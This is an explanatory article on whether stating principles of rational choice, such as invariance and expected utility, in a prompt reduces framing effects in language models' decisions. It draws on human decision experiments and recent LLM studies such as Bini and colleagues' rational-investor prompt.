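# Can stating a principle such as invariance in the prompt correct a language model's irrational choices?

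## What invariance requires and how a choice can break it

Invariance is the principle of rational choice that equivalent descriptions of a choice problem should lead to the same choice. A patient who would accept an operation with a 90% chance of survival should also accept one with a 10% chance of death, because it is the same operation. People often break this principle, and so do large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who ask such a system about a treatment or an investment may therefore get advice that depends on how they phrased the question.

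The easiest remedy is to state the principle in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. Whether this should work depends on why the model chooses inconsistently. A reminder might be enough for a model that could choose consistently but has no cue to do so, but a model that fails to recognise two descriptions as equivalent, or that cannot carry a rule through the arithmetic, would need more help. Researchers have tried reminders, lists of steps, warnings, rewritten problems and further training. Few of their prompts mention invariance explicitly. More often, the prompt instructs the model to follow expected utility, a wider principle that includes invariance.

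### Expected utility

*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) describes a choice between $800 for sure and a gamble with an 85% chance of winning $1,000 and a 15% chance of winning nothing. The gamble's expectation, which is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.85 × $1,000 + 0.15 × $0 = $850. Although this is more than $800, a large majority of people take the sure $800.

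There is nothing irrational in that. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people weigh the subjective value of money, its utility, and that each further dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. If $800 carries more than 85% of the utility of $1,000, the sure sum is the better choice. Expected utility is the same weighted average with utilities in place of dollars:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

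Here each x is a possible outcome, p its probability and u(x) its utility. In *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Briggs (2014) describes an outcome's utility as a measure of how much a person prefers it to the alternatives. Under the theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected utility. The theory does not specify what their utilities should be, so a cautious person and a bold one can both follow it and choose differently.

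Theorists derive this rule from simpler ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, list four:

- Cancellation: ignore any circumstance in which all the options turn out the same.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.
- Dominance: if one option is better in some circumstance and at least as good in every other, take it.
- Invariance: different descriptions of the same problem should yield the same preference.

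Many theorists have rejected cancellation, and some have given up transitivity, but none of those whose theories Tversky and Kahneman survey has rejected invariance. It is so basic that most theories include it as an unstated assumption rather than an axiom.

### The same money, described twice

The standard demonstration comes from a 1979 paper by the same two psychologists. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models on it in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. In the first problem, a person receives 1,000 on top of whatever they own, then chooses between a 50% chance of 1,000 more and a sure 500. In the second, the person receives 2,000, then chooses between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500.

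The two problems offer the same final amounts. The sure option leaves the person with 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 in the first problem and 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 in the second. The gamble leaves them with an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 in both. Yet most people take the sure option in the first problem and gamble in the second. This is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently, here as gains or as losses.

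The original experiment gave the two problems to different groups (though Bini and colleagues describe it as one group answering both), so it showed that the majority preference reversed, but not how many individuals would reverse theirs. A variant gives a rough lower bound on that number. Tversky and Kahneman told one group to imagine themselves $300 richer, and 72% preferred a sure gain of $100 to an even chance of gaining $200. They told another group to imagine themselves $500 richer, and only 36% preferred a sure loss of $100 to an even chance of losing $200. If the groups were alike, at least 36% of people would choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. The pattern has also held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), 4,098 people in 19 countries answered all of the 1979 items, and the results replicated for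 94% of the items, with some weakening.

Expected utility theory cannot explain the switch. Both options are worth 1,500 on average, so someone who cared only about the average would be indifferent. Suppose instead that utility is the square root of the final sum, leaving other wealth aside. The sure 1,500 then has a utility of about 38.7, and the gamble has an expected utility of (31.6 + 44.7) / 2, or about 38.2. The sure option is slightly better in both problems, because the final sums and probabilities are the same. Another utility function might favour the gamble, but it would do so in both problems.

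Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, is that people value changes from a reference point and pay little attention to final sums. We can illustrate this by applying the same square root to the change alone, leaving out the 1,000 or 2,000 already in hand. A sure gain of 500 then scores 22.4 and a 50% chance of gaining 1,000 scores 15.8, so the sure gain is better. A sure loss of 500 scores −22.4 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000 scores −15.8, so the gamble is better.

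Playing safe with gains and gambling with losses does not by itself break invariance, and Kahneman and Tversky grant that people are entitled to their own values. But it can break invariance when the same outcome can be described as either a gain or a loss. It can also cost people money, as Kahneman and Tversky found when they asked 150 people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% picked, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the two pairs already combined, all of them chose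 the better one. Researchers dispute whether framing effects in general are mistakes, but this one is hard to defend.

### When the right action follows from the stakes

In the lottery problems, the right answer depends on the chooser's utilities. In other problems the stakes are given, so a belief about the facts determines the right action. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of a student who has passed none of nine first-year courses. The college must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support (a false alarm) carries a penalty of 100, and failing to step in before the student drops out (a miss) carries a penalty of 1,000.

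Let p be the probability that the student drops out. Acting is a waste with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × 100. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × 1,000. The two are equal at the threshold

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091.

The college should act if the risk is above about 9% and hold if it is lower. At a 20% risk, for instance, acting has an expected cost of 80, compared with 200 for holding. At a 5% risk, acting has an expected cost of 95, compared with 50 for holding.

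The rule is a simple form of expected utility, with costs in place of utilities, and it makes invariance easy to test. Describing the same costs as an insurance premium, a bet, or a choice between a sure payment and an uncertain one does not change p*. A model that estimates the risk at 20% should therefore act under all of these descriptions.

### Four kinds of correction

Kahneman and Tversky could conceive of only two ways to guarantee invariance. One is to judge every option by its plain average, which they considered clearly inadequate for financial choices. The other is to turn every version of a problem into the same standard form before choosing. Business schools used to teach something like this when they told students to think in total assets and forget gains and losses, but "the advice is easier to give than to follow", as the two psychologists remark. Most of the experiments on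 language models test some version of that remark. They use four kinds of correction, which would look like this for the 1,000/2,000 problem:

- A principle prompt states an abstract rule of choice without working through the problem: "Choose the same way whether outcomes appear as gains or as losses, so long as the final sums are the same."
- A procedure prompt lists the steps for applying the rule: "For each option, add every gain or loss to the money already received, find the utility of each total, weight it by its probability, add up, and take the option with the higher result."
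- A warning prompt describes a known bias and tells the model to avoid it: "People tend to play safe with gains and gamble with losses; do not make that mistake."
- Canonicalization rewrites the problem itself: "Choose between a sure 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000."

In canonicalization, unlike the other three methods, a person or a program converts the problem into a standard form before the model sees it, so the model doesn't have to notice that two descriptions match. If both versions become exactly the same text, the difference in framing is gone and can't affect the model's choice. Success then shows that the rewriting was good, but it is weak evidence that the model can apply the principle.

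Actual prompts can combine a principle with a procedure or a warning. Bini and colleagues put the same principle before both their procedure and their warning, asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor using expected utility, so their procedure never appears without the principle. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) test an instruction that tells the model to identify the chances of success and failure, which is a step in a procedure, and to disregard positive or negative phrasing, which is close to invariance.

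### Measuring whether a correction works

One measure is the share of rational answers. Bini and colleagues ask each model each question 100 times and sort the responses into "rational", "human-like" and "other". For the 1,000/2,000 pair there are four possible patterns:

| First problem (gains) | Second problem (losses) | Obeys invariance? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | Sure option | Yes | Rational |
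| Sure option | Gamble | No | Human-like |
| Gamble | Sure option | No | Other |
| Gamble | Gamble | Yes | Other |

A model that gambles in both problems satisfies invariance but is not scored as rational, because the scoring also requires it to avoid risk. A prompt that only made such a model avoid risk more often would raise its share of rational answers without making it more consistent. The experiments also put both problems in a single prompt, so the model can detect that they match, even though it is instructed to treat them as separate.

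The category-change rate measures consistency directly. It is the share of matched prompt pairs in which a model's two answers differ. Zhang and colleagues ask, for example, about putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. One prompt gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the other states the same odds as a 40% chance of no positive outcome. The model sees each prompt separately and answers yes, no or uncertain. A move from "uncertain" to "no" counts as a change, as does a move from "yes" to "no", which the researchers also report separately as a direct reversal. The rate can be calculated without knowing the right answer, so it suits questions where nobody knows the person's utilities.

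Some of that change is noise. A language model generates text by drawing each word from a range of likely ones, so it can answer an identical prompt differently each time. Suppose a model answers yes to a prompt 90% of the time and no 10% of the time. Two of its answers to that prompt will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so a category-change rate of 18% would be no evidence of framing. The rate of disagreement between repeated answers to an identical prompt is therefore the baseline, and only disagreement above it can be attributed to the wording. A baseline is needed even with the randomness setting at zero, where Zhang and colleagues still found disagreement in 7.12% of their same-prompt comparisons.

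Stated probabilities need a baseline as well. Yamin and colleagues ask a model for a probability five times from the evidence alone and take the average. They then ask once more after introducing the costs, which should make no difference to the belief. Chance alone would produce an average gap of

√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5),

where σ_C is the spread of single answers given alongside a decision and σ_A the spread of single answers given from the evidence alone. If both spreads were 5 percentage points, a model with perfectly steady beliefs would still appear to shift by about 4.4 points.

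### Consistent answers can still be bad

A model that replied "uncertain" to everything, or recommended every gamble, would have a category-change rate of zero. Models also give consistent but wrong answers in practice. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 answered 200 medical exam questions in five prompt styles, and on 77 of them (38.5%) it chose the same wrong option every time. A doctor who rephrased one of those questions to check the answer would have been wrongly reassured. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that consistent behaviour is associated with correct answers overall, but with wrong answers on the hardest questions, where 52 of the 61 consistent cases were scored as wrong.

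Advice is even harder to judge, since there is often no correct answer to check it against. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of their scenarios do not specify what the person wants, so the category-change rate cannot show whether the advice was good. The threshold rule has a similar limit, because it takes the model's belief as given. A model that put the failing student's risk of dropping out at 2%, well under the 9% threshold, could withhold help under every description of the costs and still be coherent.

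## What people do when the principle is put to them

Researchers stated principles of choice to people long before anyone tried it on a language model. The idea goes back to Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book helped found expected utility theory. Savage once made a pair of choices that broke one of his own axioms, and he changed his mind after thinking about it. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes him: "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error." Stating the principle should help other people if, like Savage, they come to see their inconsistent choices as mistakes, but not if they still stand by those choices after considering it.

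### Savage's axiom

The axiom is a form of cancellation, the rule about ignoring whatever the options share. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known problem that leads people to break it. In its usual version, a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 determines the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
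| First problem, risky option | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second problem, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second problem, risky option | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose the safe option in the first problem and the risky one in the second. But within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option they choose. Without those tickets the two problems are identical, so cancellation requires the safe option in both or the risky option in both. Allais thought the switch was reasonable. The safe option makes a person a millionaire for certain only in the first problem, and that certainty may be worth giving up a chance of a larger prize.

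In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices that tested the axiom. People who had broken it then read an argument for following it, those who had followed it read an argument for breaking it, and everyone chose again. Few changed their answers, and breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern.

Slovic and Tversky reasoned that if a principle is rational, people who understand it better should be more willing to accept it. Savage's axiom did badly by that standard. But Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, saw little evidence that this standard could help decide between rival theories of rationality.

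### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Before anyone chose a lottery, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which of six axioms they wanted their choices to obey. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so people had to judge each rule in general. If someone picked a rule, the researchers could then use it to make a paid choice for that person. For example, someone who picked transitivity and preferred A to B and B to C would automatically get A over C. To catch people who would agree to anything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would give the same person C.

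On average, about 85% of people chose to follow an axiom and about 10% chose its opposite. They then faced lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Those who had chosen an axiom were no less likely to break it. They did so 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not chosen it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the last stage, each person saw the rule next to the choices that broke it, with an explanation of the conflict. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Across 468 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47%, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict standing in 37%. These are shares of conflicts, so a person who broke many axioms counts many times. The average also hides large differences:

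| Axiom | What it requires | Conflicts | Choices changed to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same choice whenever the same pair comes up | 52 | 79% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If A is the choice from A, B and C, it is also the choice from A and B | 63 | 78% |
| Transitivity | If A over B and B over C, then A over C | 41 | 66% |
| Branch independence | The same choice when a part that both options share changes | 22 | 55% |
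| Independence | The same choice after mixing the same lottery into both options | 96 | 34% |
| Dominance | The option with the better chance of beating any given prize | 194 | 29% |

The three axioms at the bottom all involve mixing lotteries or comparing whole spreads of prizes. People may reject these axioms or fail to see how they apply. The results for dominance suggest the second explanation, because 90% of people picked it, the most for any of the six axioms, yet people left 49% of their conflicts with it unresolved. Tiredness may also have contributed. In a version where choosing without the rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

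### Why the two experiments disagree

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts two procedures, one that asks people to endorse axioms in the abstract before confronting them with their choices, and one that confronts them directly. Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that their own approach puts less pressure on people, who in effect take their own advice rather than an experimenter's. Nielsen and Rehbeck also paid participants for their choices, which Slovic and Tversky did not.

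But the choice of axiom probably matters more. Slovic and Tversky tested cancellation, and only two of the six axioms, independence and branch independence, are forms of it. People revised their choices to fit these two axioms in about 38% of 118 conflicts, well below the rates for the top three axioms.

Even that figure may overstate the axiom's appeal. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the experiment online with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit the opposite rule just as often, so some may have been going along with whatever rule they were shown. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average were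 about equally likely to do either.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data with methods that allow for repeated answers from the same person. They found that people revised more towards the axiom than towards its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The comparison for consistency is weak because only 5% of people had picked the opposite. In a new online experiment with 451 people, they confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, but the effect was smaller. Among people who had picked a rule and broken it, the average revision rate was 21% for the axiom and 7% for its opposite. The two older experiments therefore have fairly similar results on cancellation, with most violations persisting after an explanation.

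### Do people want to obey invariance?

Neither experiment tested invariance, which is more plausibly a requirement of reason than cancellation is. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who gave conflicting answers to two descriptions of the same problem still wished to be consistent. They published no figures to support this, as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*.

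In one problem, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One version offers a choice between saving 200 people for sure and a one-third chance of saving all 600. The other describes the same options as 400 deaths for sure and a one-third chance that nobody dies. People tend to prefer the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. A 1993 study by Frisch, cited by McKenzie and colleagues, asked people who had chosen differently in the two versions whether both should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another only 47% did.

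McKenzie and colleagues have also put the principle to people in three experiments that they have yet to publish in full. In one, participants rated ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When the researchers then showed the descriptions side by side and pointed out that only the wording differed, 15% of participants changed their ratings, mostly to make them match. The researchers next presented arguments for and against invariance, and only 2% made a further change.

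The arguments had little effect in other cases either. In a medical scenario, just over half of participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be swayed by whether a doctor mentioned the 80% of patients cured or the 20% who remain sick. An argument for invariance made no significant difference, even for people who read it without the opposing argument. In the disease problem, participants rated switching as slightly reasonable on average, and the arguments barely changed their ratings. This result includes only the 53% who passed a comprehension question about the arguments, so misreading is unlikely to explain it. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that different wording might have persuaded more people.

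### The case against calling it a mistake

McKenzie and colleagues think that these participants have a point. They borrow a distinction from the psychologist David Funder, who defines an error as a departure from a rational standard in a laboratory task and a mistake as a bad judgement with consequences in real life. An optical illusion can cause an error without causing a mistake. For example, two identical tabletops in a drawing can look different because the visual system interprets the flat picture as having depth, but the same habit helps people see real tables correctly.

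They go further on framing, arguing that typical framing effects are not even errors. They dispute two assumptions needed to call it an error, under invariance, to switch choices when the wording changes: that the wording carries no relevant information, and that a rational person always has a settled ranking of the options.

Wording can carry information because speakers don't choose it at random. People tend to call a glass half empty when it used to be full, and listeners pick up on this. When experimenters asked people to pour water from a full cup into an empty one and then set down "a half-empty cup", people more often set down the cup that had been full. Similarly, a patient who hears that 85% of patients survive may infer that the treatment is better than the usual one. Such inferences seem to explain at least some framing effects. People rate a basketball player more highly if he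 "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%", but the difference is much smaller among people who know the game, who have less need to guess what a typical player achieves.

The second assumption fails when preferences are incomplete. Suppose someone values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind. At $14, they might buy it or leave it. They are not exactly indifferent, because a dollar off the price would persuade an indifferent person to buy but would leave this one undecided. Values can also conflict. One description of the disease problem may emphasize the aim of guaranteeing that some people live, and the other the aim of giving everyone a chance. If the person has no settled way to weigh these aims, the wording may decide the choice without making either answer wrong.

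Other researchers deny that the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. The sure option mentions only the 200 people saved or only the 400 who die, whereas the gamble covers everyone. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. The sure option would then be at least as good as the gamble, which saves 200 on average. But if "400 people will die" means at least 400, the sure option is no better than the gamble. On that reading, people's usual switch from the sure option to the gamble is sensible. When Kühberger (1995) stated both how many would be saved and how many would die under the sure option, the framing effect disappeared.

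### When the description leaves nothing out

These objections are much weaker when the problem gives every outcome and probability in full. McKenzie and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to read "at least" into gambles for money, such as the 1,000/2,000 problem. They also concede that nobody has shown how wording could leak useful information in such problems. Both options are described as gains or both as losses, so the wording would have to reveal a reason to favour the sure one.

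Incomplete preferences are harder to rule out, because fully describing the options does not settle a person's attitude to risk. But they cannot excuse every inconsistency. In Kahneman and Tversky's pair of gambles, the popular combination is $10 worse than another whatever happens. Choosing it violates dominance, which does not depend on complete preferences. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this is an error, though they doubt that people meet many such traps outside the laboratory. Incomplete preferences also cannot excuse an inconsistency when the stakes determine which option is better, as they do for the college deciding whether to support a failing student.

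### A test for any correction

The human experiments suggest checking whether the chooser accepts the principle, sees that it applies to the case, and revises their choice toward it. A person can do one of these without doing the next. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants accepted dominance but broke it anyway, and they often kept their choices after reading an explanation of the conflict.

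Stating a principle in the prompt gives a language model less help than those participants had, because it does not point out the conflict. If the model's choices improve, a useful check is to give it the opposite rule, "choose differently when the wording changes." If it follows that rule just as readily, it is obeying the prompt, and its improvement is not evidence that it accepts invariance. Obedience may be enough for someone who only wants consistent advice.

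## Telling a model to act as a rational investor

Bini and colleagues compared the answers of twelve language models with and without a single sentence in the prompt stating the principle of expected utility. They never explicitly told the models to make the same choice when the same options were described differently, so a model could only arrive at invariance by working it out from expected utility theory.

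### Twelve models and sixteen questions

The researchers used three models from each of four families: a large model (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B), a smaller one of the same generation (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B) and an older one (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 2 70B). GPT-4o does slightly better than GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge, so the smaller model is not always the weaker one.

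Each model answered sixteen classic questions from psychology and economics, six of them about preferences. The table gives the share of answers that counted as rational for the four large models, before the researchers told them any principle.

| Question | What most people do | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000/2,000 problem | Take the sure gain, then gamble on the loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
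| An even chance to win $110 or lose $100 | Turn it down | 100% | 34% | 12% | 100% |
| A 0.1% chance of $5,000 or a sure $5, then the same with losses | Gamble on the gain, then accept the sure loss | 92% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| A five-minute drive to save $5 on a $15 calculator, then on a $125 one | Make only the first trip | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow, then $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | Take the early money only when it comes today | 100% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
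| A bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or on one with an unknown mix | Prefer the known urn for either colour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only two of these, the 1,000/2,000 problem and the shopping trip, come close to testing invariance. In both versions of the shopping trip, the person is also buying a jacket, and the drive saves $5 on a total bill of $140.

The scoring is also stricter than expected utility theory, which allows a cautious person to refuse the even chance to win $110 or lose $100. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, for example, only someone with more than $1,100 should take the bet, and the question does not mention wealth. With the urns, someone who thinks that red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn has no reason to prefer either urn, so picking the known one twice is consistent with the theory. All four models did so every time and scored 0%.

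The ten belief questions depend much less on taste. One is whether a large or a small hospital will record more days on which over 60% of newborns are boys. The answer is the small hospital, because small samples vary more. Other questions test for errors such as the gambler's fallacy, anchoring on an irrelevant number, and overconfidence. The large models did much better on the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five.

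Compared with the older models, the newer large models were 41 percentage points more likely to answer a belief question rationally but 23 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally. Their preference answers were also 27 points more likely to match the usual human mistake. Large models differed from small models of the same generation in a similar way, though the increase in human-like preferences could be due to chance.

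Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, passes on human preferences, while more data and computing power help a model learn statistics. They did not test this. The models' training data may also have included discussions of the questions. A textbook gives the correct answer to the hospital question, but for the 1,000/2,000 problem it is likely to focus on what most people chose.

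### One sentence about expected utility

The researchers then added a sentence at the top of each prompt telling the model to answer as "a rational investor who makes decisions using the 'expected utility' framework". Averaged over the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 points on belief questions. The evidence for the gain on belief questions is weaker, significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%. The share of human-like answers to belief questions hardly fell, so most of that gain came from answers that had been neither rational nor human-like.

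These are small improvements. Without the sentence, the four large models answered preference questions rationally about 25% of the time, so a gain of four points would raise that to only about 29%.

The published averages also cannot rule out that the sentence fully corrected a few cases and did nothing for the rest. Twelve models and six preference questions make 72 combinations, and the large models, at least, usually gave the same answer to a question nearly every time. If three of the 72 combinations switched from never rational to always rational and the others did not change, the average would rise by 4.2 points.

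Bini and colleagues also told models to act as a "real-world retail investor", without stating a principle. Rational answers to preference questions fell by 3.9 points, and answers to belief questions did not change significantly. This role alone shifted preferences about as far as the rational investor role and the theory together had shifted them in the other direction. We would expect this pattern if models play whatever character the prompt assigns. It is some evidence that they follow the prompt, but much weaker evidence that they accept expected utility as a standard for their own choices.

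An earlier attempt had even less success. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked GPT-4 to choose between gambles and sure sums, and told it to be averse to risk or losses, not to be averse to them, or to seek them. These instructions described an attitude rather than a rule for choosing. GPT-4's choices about gains shifted only slightly, and telling it not to be averse made its choices about losses more cautious, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Trouble calculating averages probably wasn't the reason, because the prompt stated the gamble's expected value. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made little difference. A single worked example did change GPT-4's behaviour, but the example showed a risk-averse or loss-averse choice, so the model picked up a bias from it.

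### Whether the model reasons differently

To find out why their rational-investor sentence had an effect, Bini and colleagues asked the model to accompany each answer to a preference question with a confidence rating from 0 to 1 and a letter, A if its reasoning was mainly intuitive or B if it was mainly analytical. The sentence raised the share of confidence ratings above 0.9 by 6.6 percentage points and the share of Bs by 11.4 points. The retail-investor role lowered these shares by 6.0 and 8.0 points.

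The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether an effect works through an intermediate step. B answers were 40 points more likely to be rational than A answers. The 11.4-point rise in B answers should therefore add about 0.114 × 40 = 4.6 points of rational answers, which is roughly the whole effect. When the researchers held the letter and the confidence rating constant, the effect of the sentence fell from 4.3 points to 0.1.

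They conclude that the role works through confidence and type of reasoning. The order of the answer makes this doubtful. A language model writes from beginning to end, and the template asked for the choice first, then the confidence rating, then an explanation of under 50 words, and finally the letter, so the letter cannot have caused the choice. It might still reflect some calculation inside the model before it began to write. But the model might also pick whichever letter suits the choice it has already made, and then holding the letter constant would shrink the effect of the sentence without explaining it.

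### Two longer prompts

To obey invariance in the 1,000/2,000 problem, a model has to apply the theory to total wealth and not to gains and losses alone, but the single sentence leaves this out.

Bini and colleagues supplied this in a procedure prompt of about 150 words, which followed the rational-investor sentence. For each option, it told the model to:

1. List every possible level of wealth, including the money the person already has.
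2. Find the utility of each level, using a function in which every further dollar adds less than the one before.
3. Weight each utility by its probability.
4. Add up the results.

The model then had to choose the option with the highest total and show its working. Anyone who follows these steps will choose the sure option in both versions of the 1,000/2,000 problem.

The researchers also wrote a warning prompt of about 230 words, again placed after the rational-investor sentence. They had GPT-4o summarize Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, and that summary makes up most of the prompt. It lists five human tendencies, including giving losses more weight than equal gains and overrating small probabilities. The one most closely related to invariance is that people choose inconsistently "when identical problems are presented in different ways". The prompt ends by telling the model, as a rational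 investor, to avoid the mistakes the summary describes.

Bini and colleagues tested these prompts on only three questions: the 1,000/2,000 problem, the bet to win $110 or lose $100, and the 0.1% chance of $5,000. They compared each longer prompt with the rational-investor sentence alone. Adding the procedure lowered the share of rational answers by about 10 points, though this drop could be due to chance. Adding the summary and warning lowered it by about 29 points and raised the share of human-like answers by about 20. (The figures in an April 2025 draft were 26 and 18 points.) The sentence alone had raised the share of rational answers by only 4 points on these questions, so that share was roughly 25 points lower with the summary and warning than with no instruction.

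Three questions are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers sensibly account for the correlation between answers to the same question, but this leaves only three independent groups of answers, too few for reliable margins of error. Taken at face value, their figures are compatible with the procedure doing anything from 24 points of harm to 5 points of good. This evidence is too weak to conclude that procedures don't work.

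### Is it information overload?

Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information can overload a model, even when the information is useful. As evidence, they cite a forecasting task in which they gave models a chart of 40 values from a random series and asked for the next few. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made nearly rational short-term forecasts when told only that the process was stable and random. When the researchers described the kind of formula behind the series, the same models overestimated how far past movements would persist. The description had not changed people's forecasts in the original experiment.

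That result is puzzling, but "overload" seems the wrong word, because the added information was little more than a sentence. Longer additions can also help. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested language models in auctions and other strategic settings. It found that presenting payoffs in ways inspired by prospect theory often made the models play worse, but guiding them through the possible cases or describing the mechanism produced large improvements. The content of the added text seems to matter more than its length.

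The pattern of errors also fits copying better than overload as an explanation of the warning's effect. If the long summary had only cancelled the effect of the opening sentence, the models should have lost the 4 points that sentence had gained, not 29. About 20 of the 29 lost points went to the pattern that the summary describes, whereas confusion might have scattered the answers. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) likewise concludes that accounts of human biases can worsen a model's own.

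Some models may have overcorrected. According to the summary, people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. A model that reversed this pattern would gamble on the gain in the 1,000/2,000 problem and accept the sure loss, which counts as neither rational nor human-like. But only about 8 points went to that category, so overcorrection cannot be the main explanation.

The procedure does not describe any human pattern for a model to copy, so if it failed, the failure needs a different explanation. The models may not have had room to carry out the steps. The standard template asked for the choice first and then an explanation of under 50 words, so any calculation in the explanation came too late to inform the choice.

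The models may also have followed the procedure correctly and lost marks for it. The steps call for a utility function that makes the chooser cautious, but the prompt doesn't state the chooser's existing wealth. A model that assumed savings of $1,000 and used the logarithm of wealth as its utility should turn down the bet to win $110 or lose $100, and the researchers would score that answer as human-like. If 30% of the answers to this one question changed this way, they would account for the entire 10-point fall.

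A direct test of overload would replace the summary with an equally long passage on an irrelevant topic. If the share of rational answers fell just as far, length would be the likely cause. Bini and colleagues did not run this test, so their results cannot separate the effect of a prompt's length from that of its content.

### Separating the role from the principle

The main experiment has a similar gap because its sentence gives the model a role (an investor), a trait (rational) and a theory (expected utility) all at once. Either the theory or the instruction to be a rational investor might have been enough on its own, and researchers would have to test each part separately to find out. The role is a plausible cause, since the retail-investor prompt changed the models' choices without mentioning any theory.

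Another difficulty is that the questions are famous. A model given the phrase "expected utility" with the 1,000/2,000 problem may recall what textbooks say about the theory and that problem. It could then give the rational answer without applying the principle, and the same instruction might not help when a user asks it to compare two mortgages. Ross and colleagues reworded their own questions to reduce this risk, but acknowledge that they could not rule it out.

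*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes earlier work by Chen and colleagues on a less familiar task, forecasting stock returns. The models' forecasts extended recent trends, and telling the models to reason in a fully rational way had little effect. This result concerns beliefs rather than preferences, but so did Bini and colleagues' weaker result.

### Newer models

All twelve models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several later studies have measured how newer models choose by default. Their results give an idea of how much is left for the rational-investor prompt to correct, although the studies did not use the prompt itself.

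In many cases there is very little irrationality to correct. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices that resemble the classic problems without duplicating them. They compared each model's answers with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. The study used only three basic pairs of options, so it covers a narrow range of choices.

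Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing, but their measure differs from invariance. They count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice between the gain and loss versions. This is right when gains turn into losses of the same size, because the option with the higher average gain then has the higher average loss. In the 1,000/2,000 problem, the final sums are the same in both versions, so a consistent chooser should not reverse.

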